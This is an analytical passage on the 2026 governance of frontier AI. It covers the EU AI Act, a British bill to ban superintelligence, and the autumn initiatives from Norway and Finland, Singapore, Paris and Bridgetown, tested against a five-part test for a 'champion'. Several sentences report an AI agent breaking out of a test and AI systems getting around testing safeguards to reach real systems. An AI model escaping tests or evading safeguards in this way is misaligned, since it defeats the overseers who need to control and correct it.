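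The best argument for counting the Act as championing is that rules for a large market spread to other markets. A company that sells one model everywhere may well test it only once, to the European standard. The Act could therefore influence American developers more than a treaty that the United States refused to join. This is a good reason to value the Act, but the effect depends on companies finding a single standard convenient and on compliance costing them less than losing the European market. A company told to stop developing a model would have good reason to give up the European market and continue elsewhere.

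National laws have sometimes come before a treaty. Belgium banned landmines before a treaty did, but no treaty negotiations followed its ban on depleted uranium ammunition. A domestic law's effect depends on whether its authors then look for partners.

The EU has done little of that for frontier models. The Commission negotiated the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI on the EU's behalf and signed it in September 2024. A British minister described the convention in the Lords as the world's first international agreement on AI, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires its members to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban, but leaves the decision to them. EU governments were also divided. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules on the models underlying AI products and preferred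 codes of conduct.

On the five-part test, the EU has therefore set specific rules only inside its own borders, and most of them do not set limits. It has convened no talks on a rule for frontier AI and gathered no core group, so it fails both of those parts. It has accepted some friction with the United States, where companies and the Trump administration have complained loudly about its digital laws. It went ahead without the great powers, but a legislature does not need their consent to regulate its own market, so this is weak evidence of how the EU would act in a negotiation.

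### Two open letters in search of a government

Neither candidate for state champion was responding to a mass campaign for a ban. Those campaigns grew from the autumn of 2025, and no government had adopted their demands by mid-September 2026.

| Date | Who asked | What they asked for | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | An international agreement on "red lines" by the end of 2026 | No government opened talks |
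| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | No government adopted it |
| January 2026 | Lord Hunt, in the House of Lords | British proposals for an international moratorium | The minister made no commitment |
| September 2026 | Alex Sobel's bill and more than 70 members of Parliament | A British ban and a worldwide agreement | The government refused to support the bill |
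| September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | A permanent American ban and a federal department for AI | Contrary to the Trump administration's policy |

The red lines call appeared during the opening weeks of the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent initial signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It gave governments a date, which they could ignore because no host had set it, and left them to decide what the red lines should be. Its examples ranged from AI control of nuclear weapons to systems that copy themselves without permission. Clement-Jones, who signed it, told the Lords that it included a ban on superintelligence, which suggests that even its supporters did not all interpret it the same way.

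The Future of Life Institute published the superintelligence statement a month later, with a clearer demand but no date. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes its signatories as a broad coalition of AI scientists, Nobel laureates, policymakers and faith leaders. By January 2026, according to Baroness Foster in the Lords, 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed it. The statement asked for a prohibition but did not name a government to propose it or a forum in which to negotiate it.

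It was difficult to campaign on a harm that had not happened. The campaigners could not point to anyone injured by superintelligence, so they relied on the authority of the people who signed. The incidents of the summer of 2026 helped them more, because an AI agent had actually broken out of a test. But nobody was hurt, and ministers could call it a security failure. The causal chain is easier to show than it is for depleted uranium or small arms, because only a few companies are trying to build superintelligence and they say so openly.

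### Legislators and their bills

ControlAI, a campaign group, approached legislators directly, one at a time. By July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers supported its campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a threat to national and global security, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed that success would also mean serious investment in Britain's own AI. A government could do much of this without banning anything.

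Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with a much stricter demand on 8 September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that ControlAI drew up the bill and that such private members' bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Sobel belongs to the governing party, but his bill was not government policy. Neither was the treaty that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, proposed that week in letters to Burnham and the UN Secretary-General. Jones wanted governments to regulate the development of superintelligence and said he was not asking for a ban on innovation.

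The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* that ControlAI published defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the police, the intelligence services or the government. Nobody could safely establish whether a finished system had this ability, so the draft also makes it a crime to automate AI research and obliges developers to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous weapons. Offenders could face life imprisonment, and companies could face fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

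A ban on automating AI research would affect work that companies want to do now, some of it at Google DeepMind in London. This weakens the suggestion that Britain has nothing to give up. It also makes the demand less simple than "ban superintelligence" sounds, and opponents in any negotiation would start by disputing the definitions, as France and Britain did over cluster munitions in Lima.

Members of the Lords had already set out most of the arguments in January. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would obstruct it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first, and said that whoever did so would probably take everything. The minister,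 Baroness Lloyd, answered that regulators should deal with AI where people use it, and that Britain aimed to be a global leader in developing it.

Markham assumes that superintelligence would obey its owner. Sobel disagrees in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, writing that such a system would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, concludes that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because none has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. If governments came to believe this, superintelligence would resemble blinding lasers, which no large military power defended in the end. Those who agree with Markham think it is closer to nuclear weapons. The two sides disagree about whether anyone could control such a system, which is a technical question that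 diplomacy cannot settle.

In the United States, Senator Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled their bill to ban AI superintelligence on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Pinsent Masons had judged it unlikely to get far in a Republican-majority Congress. A separate bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with shutting down dangerous systems. ControlAI also works in Germany and Canada, and Canadian legislators made their own appeals in 2026. None of these efforts had produced a ban by early October, when Breese found that no country had a law specific to superintelligence.

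Legislators helped the landmine campaign by passing laws in the United States and Belgium before Canada took it up. ControlAI's draft tries to go further and create a champion by law. It would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, to host or co-host a ministerial meeting at least every six months, and to report to Parliament on Britain's negotiating aims and the forums it might use. It also calls for the agreement to include ways of inducing other states to join. But it sets no date for a treaty, and a minister who disliked the idea could comply by hosting two meetings a year and reporting that no agreement had been reached.

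## Frontier AI in the autumn of 2026: initiatives from Norway, Finland, France, Singapore and Barbados

While ControlAI was trying to make Britain a champion through legislation, leaders of other countries took up frontier AI themselves. Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, five governments launched or hosted four initiatives: a call by Norway and Finland, a proposal by Singapore, a declaration agreed in Paris and a summit in Barbados. More than thirty governments and about ten AI companies signed at least one of the resulting texts. None of the four initiatives would stop anyone from building or using a model, though some could later lead to a rule that would.

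An observer could have seen at the time that the political moment was favourable. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI in the General Assembly's opening week, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). A UN-backed scientific panel warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling" after the break-in at Hugging Face (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). Two days later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Industry support makes a rule easier to agree but may also weaken it. British arms makers, for example, supported the Arms Trade Treaty, which bans no weapon.

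### Norway and Finland ask for testing

Jonas Gahr Støre was in touch with other leaders before the General Assembly's opening week. He said on 16 September that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had admitted that they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). Støre, who had launched the process that banned cluster munitions, issued the call five days later with Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland.

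The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is short enough to fit on a page. It contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
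3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request is oddly addressed to companies, which cannot make a test mandatory for themselves. A legislature could require one, but the leaders did not promise to pass any law. The second request mostly continues what Britain's network of testing bodies was already doing, with more emphasis on poorer countries.

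The third comes closest to a limit, because states would meet when a model crossed a capability threshold. Such a threshold is a level of ability that governments would treat as a warning, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. The leaders did not set any thresholds, say who should, or specify what the meeting could decide. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the call as seeking binding international oversight, but the signatories asked states only to explore an institution.

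Støre went further in the press release that accompanied the call, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). He said that development of the most advanced models had to proceed at a pace that lets people keep control of it. Taken literally, this would mean a limit that holds back any developer who went faster. The text that other leaders signed does not include this requirement. It says that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, which governments can agree to without agreeing on a maximum pace.

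By 21 September, 22 leaders had signed the call, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission supported the call.

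Five of the ten states that had steered the landmine treaty were on the first list of signatories to the AI call: Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and South Africa. Austria, which had led on nuclear and autonomous weapons, was not. The number of signatories is respectable by the standards of earlier campaigns, since Norwegian officials had hoped for only about 30 governments at their first conference on cluster munitions. But the 46 governments that accepted the Oslo Declaration in February 2007 committed to concluding a treaty with prohibitions by the end of 2008. The signatories of the AI call have no deadline or draft text, and nobody has invited them to a conference.

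Their signatures are also weak evidence that they would support a limit. Eleven of the first 20 signatories belong to NATO. As a NATO member, Norway could host a conference about the effects of nuclear explosions, but it did not support the ban that came out of the campaign. The signatories might likewise find it easy to endorse testing but much harder to endorse a prohibition that Washington opposed.

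Norway's later work on the subject has been cooperative and fairly modest. On 12 November its digitalisation minister and Britain's AI minister signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two countries will exchange methods for testing models and look for ways to make their international initiatives reinforce each other. They also hope to work together on computing equipment and military AI. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention a negotiation.

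### Singapore names a treaty but rules out a halt

Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, and governments can add detailed obligations later. The best-known example, the UN climate convention of 1992, set no binding emissions targets for any country, but the Kyoto Protocol added them for industrialised countries five years later. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, whose foreign minister signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, also asked for a common legal framework for AI in his address.

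Of the four initiatives, Singapore's was the only one to name a type of treaty. Balakrishnan also wanted "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do" and ways to intervene when they misbehave. A rule forbidding an AI system to take some action would count as a limit on frontier AI, so in this respect Singapore went further than Norway and Finland. But Balakrishnan did not say which actions he had in mind. He came closest when he asked whether people wanted a human or an AI to control the nuclear button.

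He rejected the limit campaigners most wanted, saying it was "too late to call for a halt" because of rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already had frontier models. He compared rules to the brakes on a fast car and said they would let people move faster with more confidence.

Lateness alone is a poor objection to a halt. Governments banned landmines and cluster munitions long after armies had stockpiled them, and a halt to further development would not require anyone to get rid of existing models. His point about incentives is much stronger. Most states that gave up landmines did not need them for their defence, whereas a halt would mainly restrict American and Chinese companies that expect enormous returns.

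Singapore had signed the Norwegian-Finnish call earlier in the week, and Balakrishnan presented the convention as one possibility among several. Singapore has not offered to host talks on the convention or circulated a draft. Balakrishnan also suggested an international body that could do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. The agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states are keeping their commitments, so a similar body for AI would need states to make commitments it could check.

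### The Paris declaration brings in the companies

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace, with about 50 participants attending in person or by video. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is the longest of the autumn texts and the only one that AI developers signed alongside governments.

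The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The risks they list include misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as "model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to store them in a shared public repository.

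Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms for shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". The last phrase matters because the European Union's AI Act largely does not cover what a company does with a model before putting it on the market. Governments promise less, but one quite concrete commitment is to provide confidential channels through which employees of AI companies can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

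However, the declaration does not prohibit anything. It requires developers to have a way to shut a model down but describes no situation in which they must use it. It cites the Seoul commitments of 2024 but omits the companies' promise to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, so on this point it is weaker than what some of the same companies had already accepted.

The wording also leaves developers considerable discretion. They agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. Anthropic, which had reportedly withheld its latest model from Britain's testing institute, could sign the Paris text and continue to withhold the model by arguing that an outside test was not appropriate in that case. Everyone promises to comply with the standards that national authorities set or recognise, so companies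 whose government sets none have nothing to comply with.

Counts of the signatories differ, partly because more joined over the following two weeks. The day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026) named six countries in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The Dutch list, as of 9 November, also includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

| Date of count | Norwegian-Finnish call | Paris declaration | Who counted |
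|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | | Finland's president |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the Commission | | Stanciuc |
| 9 November | | 9 governments, 9 companies | Dutch government |
| 10 November | | 6 countries, 10 companies | Stanciuc |
| 20 November | 32 states and the Commission | 17 states, 10 developers | Gill, for the UN |
| 23 November | | 18 heads of state or government, 11 AI leaders | Macron |

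The Paris text has no deadline, and no second meeting was announced. The signatories commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early warning systems, but they set no time limit for reports. They leave open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

Two weeks later, in a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that the declaration would have more force if companies had to agree to its principles to gain access to markets. This would be a serious threat if it came from the whole European Union, but France cannot set the terms of the single market alone. The condition would also cover only testing and disclosure, so a company that met it could still build whatever it liked.

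### Bridgetown asks for a framework within a year

Barbados and the United Nations co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 people took part, while the organisers had expected about 150. Participants came from governments, technology companies, testing institutes, universities and private groups. The agenda did not cover military uses of AI.

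At the close, Secretary-General António Guterres called on UN member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica reported that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

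That is the closest any of the four initiatives came to a deadline, but the framework it applies to would not bind anyone. Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. A Secretary-General also cannot make governments keep to a timetable. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so somebody else will have to press for it for nearly all of that year.

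The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic amount of computing power. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said the summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). Xinhua reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

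Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados made a sharper demand during the summit. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, she said yes, and that the switch had to be a condition of the sale. She also thought a laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

A government could write both demands into its own law without waiting for a treaty. The switch would let it halt a model's use within its borders, so Mottley was asking for the power to impose a limit. The switch would not affect what a developer built in its home country, and the developer might give up 300,000 customers in Barbados rather than accept the condition. The demand would have more influence if many countries made it together, but Mottley has not published a text for others to adopt.

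The discussions also showed why a coalition for limits could be harder to assemble than the coalition against landmines. The heavily mined countries had no interest in more mines, but many developing countries want more AI and fear being left out at least as much as they fear the models. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Even the Norwegian-Finnish call is for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits". Governments can easily support both safety and access in a declaration, but a rule that halted the development of better models might force them to choose between them.

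### Whether testing should come first

CeSIA, a French AI safety group that had helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said the Paris declaration lacked force because its signatories had not agreed on shared limits on risk. Less than two months before the Global Call's deadline for an international agreement, France had brought together many of the people needed to reach one but had not asked them to do so.

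The Future of Life Institute was friendlier but wanted much the same thing. Its policy director, Mark Brakel, welcomed the Norwegian-Finnish proposal for an international institution and the companies' offer to admit inspectors as "excellent first steps" (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*). He also asked countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more capable ones so that each generation speeds up work on the next. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had asked for the same limit, to last until researchers knew how to make the practice safe.

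Aguirre, the institute's president, had set out a longer list four days earlier. It included licences to develop or release a system, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. Companies that could not meet basic safety requirements would lose access to national markets, an idea close to Macron's later proposal.

In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Rebecca Finlay (2026) takes the more patient view that governments already have the roadmap they need to deal with the risks. The case for starting with tests and reports is reasonably strong. States cannot enforce a threshold that nobody can measure, and they will not agree on which capabilities to forbid while their experts test in different ways. Companies that would fight a ban have accepted testing. Even Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance, because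 he thinks a future agreement between the United States and China will depend on it.

Norway's experience with cluster munitions supports both sides. Tests and field counts of the M-85 bomblet did much to defeat the governments that wanted to keep it, and without those figures Britain might have held out. But the Norwegian tests counted against the weapon only because the government had already set a maximum failure rate, which the bomblets narrowly exceeded. Without that limit, officials could have called the same result excellent. CeSIA's complaint applies here because the signatories of the autumn texts have agreed to measure models but have not agreed on what result would be too high.

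The M-85 also shows the risk of relying on tests alone, since it failed far more often in Lebanon than on the Norwegian range. The leaders who signed the Norwegian-Finnish call wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and reached real systems, so they knew that a model can behave in ways its testers don't expect.

Some weak first agreements have led to stronger ones, but others have not. The weak landmines protocol of 1996 angered enough governments that they wrote a ban outside that forum the following year. The small-arms programme of 2001 was still not binding 25 years later. The outcomes differed largely because Canada treated the weak landmines protocol as a reason to leave the forum. None of the governments behind the autumn initiatives has yet described testing as a step towards a prohibition, and Singapore ruled out the most obvious prohibition.

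### The American and Chinese responses

Aguirre reports that President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week that Norway and Finland published their call. The United States did not sign the call or the Paris declaration, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting. It planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, where governments would not be asked to sign a negotiated text.

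American companies were more willing than their government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris, while Google and Meta did not. The arms cases offer no close parallel, because the armed forces that wanted a weapon usually spoke through their own governments. A declaration can therefore influence some American laboratories without Washington's consent, as long as it asks for things they are willing to do. The American government would have to enforce any limit that a company disliked.

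China also stayed off the first list of the Norwegian-Finnish call and did not sign in Paris. Chinese experts were due in Bridgetown, and China's state news agency covered Guterres's proposal without criticism. Balakrishnan said in New York on 25 September that China had missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation, and had no intention of missing this revolution. If that explains its policy, Beijing would refuse a halt that preserved the current ranking of countries, but it might accept one that bound the United States equally.

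Both powers had joined the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, in which 86 countries called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Critics said the text was too generic to protect anyone. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* describes the declaration's contents as voluntary initiatives with no concrete commitment to regulate. The autumn texts are also voluntary, but they call for independent evaluation of models, and the Norwegian-Finnish text raises the prospect of an international body that could verify what developers do. The two powers may have been avoiding such scrutiny, although neither gave it as a reason.

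According to Garekar, the United States and China were also making early efforts in late September to set up a dialogue on AI safety, at about the time Trump and Xi Jinping were meeting on a state visit. On 23 September, Guterres urged competitors to cooperate and warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)).

A bilateral agreement could make a middle-power champion less necessary, because the two countries hold most of what a limit would restrict, but it could also create an opening for one. Sweden spent two decades asking for a ban on blinding lasers, and when the Pentagon changed its policy, governments adopted one within weeks because a proposal and a conference were ready. No comparable proposal on frontier AI was ready in the autumn of 2026. A dialogue is also far from an agreement, and two governments that talk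 only to each other may settle on terms that suit their own companies.

### The five-part test

| Part of the test | Norway and Finland | Singapore | France | Barbados |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands a rule that says what must stop | No: testing, reporting and a possible institution | No: "clear limits", but none named | No: disclosure, evaluation and a means of shutdown | No: talks on a voluntary framework |
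| Convenes talks with a deadline and a text | No | No | Partly: one meeting with a text, no deadline | Partly: a summit and a one-year target, no draft |
| Recruits a core group | Partly: many signatories, no shared plan for talks | No | Partly: governments and companies, no shared plan for talks | Partly: the UN as co-host |
| Accepts cost | Little so far | Little so far | Little so far | Little so far |
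| Goes on without the great powers | Partly: published without them | Untested | Partly: published without them | Untested |

None of the five governments is a champion of limits on frontier AI, because none has asked for them, which is the first part of the test. Norway and Finland have come closest to championing a different rule, a duty to test and report. They recruited widely and quickly, and they published the call without the two countries whose companies it mostly concerns, but they have not opened a negotiation on it.

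France did the most to turn general concern into written commitments, and it has more to lose than the others because Mistral, one of the companies that signed, is French. In 2023 France had argued against binding rules on the models underlying AI products. A French demand for a limit would therefore persuade other governments more than the same demand from a country with no developer of its own. Mistral's American competitors also accepted every term of the declaration that applied to Mistral.

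The last row of the table overstates what Norway, Finland and France have done. To meet the test of going on without the great powers, a government must continue a negotiation that they oppose or refuse to join, which is much harder than publishing a declaration they have not signed. Canada, for example, named a date for a treaty while all five permanent members of the Security Council opposed negotiating one that way.

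It is early to judge what these governments will do, since the Norwegian-Finnish call was less than three months old in early December 2026. In the autumn of 2005, Norway's coalition promised to work for a ban on cluster bombs, and it announced its conference 13 months later. The first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons did not demand a ban, but 122 states adopted one four years later under different leadership. The cluster bomb comparison is only partly reassuring, because Norway promised to work for a ban from the start, while neither it nor Finland has promised any limit on AI.

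The British government may be the next to try. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and on 30 November he called for international agreement on four guardrails. The presidency would let him host a scheduled meeting that includes both the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the text.

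## What would lead a government to champion limits on frontier AI

No government has yet championed a limit on frontier AI, but scholars have studied why governments took up other moral causes, such as debt relief and the abolition of the slave trade. Their explanations suggest what to look for in the governments that spoke up about AI in the autumn of 2026.

### Low costs and sympathetic decision-makers

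Joshua Busby, the political scientist who has worked on this question the longest, examines Jubilee 2000 in *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (2007). The campaign sought to write off the unpayable debts of the poorest countries by the end of 2000. Rich governments promised about $27 billion in new relief in June 1999, but the American share depended on Congress. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was known for comparing foreign aid to throwing money down ratholes. In September 2000, the singer Bono talked to him about the biblical idea of a jubilee year, and Helms came to support debt relief. Congress approved $435 million the next month.

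Busby explains a government's decision to adopt a cause by costs, values and gatekeepers, the people with enough power to block or delay a policy. Governments adopt a cause fairly readily if it fits the country's values and costs little. If it costs a lot, the campaign needs gatekeepers who think the values at stake are important, and every additional gatekeeper makes that harder. The United States has by far the most gatekeepers of the seven large industrial democracies Busby studies. He told the Strauss Center, for *Strauss Distinguished Scholar Releases New Book on Moral Movements and Foreign Policy* (2010), that governments may embrace a cause "despite not because of what campaigners do".

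If governments considered only direct cost, the champion of a limit on frontier AI should come from a country with no developer near the frontier, such as Norway or Barbados. But Busby adds that ministers compare their own country's costs with those of other countries. A French minister would dislike a limit that bound Mistral but not OpenAI, however little it cost France.

Britain has few gatekeepers. During the debt campaign, the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, could approve relief almost alone and already favoured it, so the country with the strongest campaign was also the one where campaigning was least needed. On AI, the same concentration of power has worked against campaigners, because the government could decline to ban superintelligence. But if a prime minister changed his mind, British policy could change within weeks.

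Busby's theory only partly fits frontier AI. It explains why governments accept commitments that are already on offer, but starting a negotiation requires more of a government. The causes he studies also mostly benefit foreigners, whereas a minister who believed the warnings about AI would be protecting voters at home. That should make a champion more likely. But every country would benefit from the added safety, including those that did nothing to secure it, so each government has a reason to wait for another to lead.

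According to Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, states almost never make large sacrifices for a moral cause, and the great exception is Britain's sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Busby (2018), in *Are the Kids Alright*, reads them as arguing that the campaign succeeded because it became part of a fight against corruption in Britain. AI campaigners might look for similar allies among people who worry about their jobs or about the power of technology companies.

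### Why Støre said he acted

Jonas Gahr Støre explained his reasons in an interview with Digi.no shortly before he and Alexander Stubb published their call. He found it very thought-provoking that the leaders of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own firms, and he compared them to arms makers who admit to losing control of their products. Digi.no names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who had spoken out. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had written the week before that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to wipe out humanity within a decade.

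AI companies have themselves warned about their products, which is help that none of the arms campaigns had. Campaigners against cluster munitions, for example, had to disprove official assurances. Sceptics suspect company heads of exaggerating the power of their products to impress investors, or of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The workers' appeal is harder to explain by either motive.

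Støre's comparison would justify stronger measures than he asked for. A government whose arms maker had lost control of a weapon would stop the production line, but Norway and Finland called for testing, reporting and a possible institution. This is partly because Norway can close a Norwegian arms factory but has no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco. When the broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call would change, he accepted that the question was fair. He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means it had, since a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

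The two sponsors also seem to want different things. Støre had called for a pace that lets people keep control, but Stubb said the world could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he thought cooperation was the best way forward (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). Stubb regards slowing down as an alternative to his own policy, so he is some way from championing a limit.

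Leaders' public reasons are weak evidence of their motives, but the timing supports Støre's account. The political scientist John Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. It opens when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the political mood is favourable, and it soon closes. Busby, who draws on Kingdon, observes that scheduled conferences help because leaders must have a policy on whatever is on the agenda. In September 2026 the company leaders drew attention to the problem and the UN General Assembly provided the occasion, but a proposal for a limit was missing. Leaders can sign a one-page text about testing at a few days' notice, but a prohibition needs definitions that officials have already debated. Norwegian officials were already working on cluster munitions when the war in Lebanon drew attention to the weapons.

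### Status

A government may also lead on a moral cause to gain standing. Ingebritsen (2002), in *Norm Entrepreneurs*, describes the Nordic countries as militarily weak and economically dependent states that deliberately promote new standards of conduct on the environment, peacemaking and aid. Björkdahl (2013), in *Ideas and Norms in Swedish Peace Policy*, argues that this strategy gives a small state such as Sweden more influence than its size would suggest.

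*Moral authority and status in International Relations* (Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest account of the motive. It argues that small states risk going unnoticed, whereas other governments recognise a middle power for some speciality. The Netherlands provides international law, Switzerland acts as a go-between, and Norway has long wanted a reputation for doing good. Norway measures itself mainly against Canada, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, and all but the last two were on the first list of signatories to the Norwegian-Finnish call.

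Concern for prestige has also led larger countries to act. Busby (2010) finds in *Conclusions and the future of principled advocacy* that campaigners succeeded by presenting an issue as a test of international citizenship. Japan supported debt relief on those terms, Japan and Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and France and Britain ratified the statute of the International Criminal Court.

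The desire for status explains why so many governments launched AI initiatives better than it explains what they proposed. Leaders gain status when they announce an initiative, whether or not its text forbids anything. Competition for credit may have done some harm, since four initiatives appeared within nine weeks in the autumn and none had a core group behind it. Norway and Britain apparently saw this risk, because in November they agreed to look for ways to make their initiatives reinforce each other.

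The wish for status can also hold a government back. Wohlforth and colleagues point out that small states want the respect of their peers but also want the great powers to see them as useful allies. A Norwegian campaign against American AI companies might win praise at the United Nations but make the US government less willing to listen to Norway. On nuclear weapons, Norway eventually put its standing in NATO ahead of its reputation as a champion of disarmament.

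### Campaigners to work with

Canada and Norway both relied on expert campaigners, and a government that championed AI limits could also draw on some. ControlAI has already drafted a British law, and many of the people warning about frontier models work on building them. Few of the diplomats who negotiated about landmines could have called on such insiders.

However, AI campaigners do not all want the same thing. They have asked for a ban on superintelligence, a set of red lines, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, each a fairly clear request by itself. Busby's later work with Ethan Kapstein found that movements do badly without a coherent request, and Busby gives the Occupy movement as an example. A foreign ministry would have to choose one of the AI campaigners' requests and find out which tests could show that a company had not complied.

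A willing government could pay for that work, as Norway did on cluster munitions. The lack of an agreed demand therefore makes a champion's job harder, but it doesn't explain well why no champion has appeared.

### Dependence on America and the wish for European AI

Costs explain more about whether a government will champion limits. Just over three weeks after hosting the meeting that produced the Paris declaration, Emmanuel Macron was back at the Élysée with European leaders and company heads, this time to speed up AI. He said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The French presidency estimated that projects from eight large companies could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's output by 2030–2035.

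At the same gathering, seven countries launched a non-profit research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts the laboratory's starting resources at more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners. The countries also plan to contribute 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. This is small compared with what the leading American developers use. The founders include Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, which had all signed the Norwegian-Finnish call in September.

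Investing in AI and limiting it are compatible in principle, much as a country can run nuclear power stations and renounce nuclear weapons. The new laboratory is meant to explore approaches beyond today's language models, and a ban on superintelligence might not affect most of its work. Combining the two is harder politically, because a president who has told voters and companies that Europe must win a race cannot easily propose that everyone stop. Each new project also creates jobs and shareholders that a later limit would threaten, so championing one will probably become harder.

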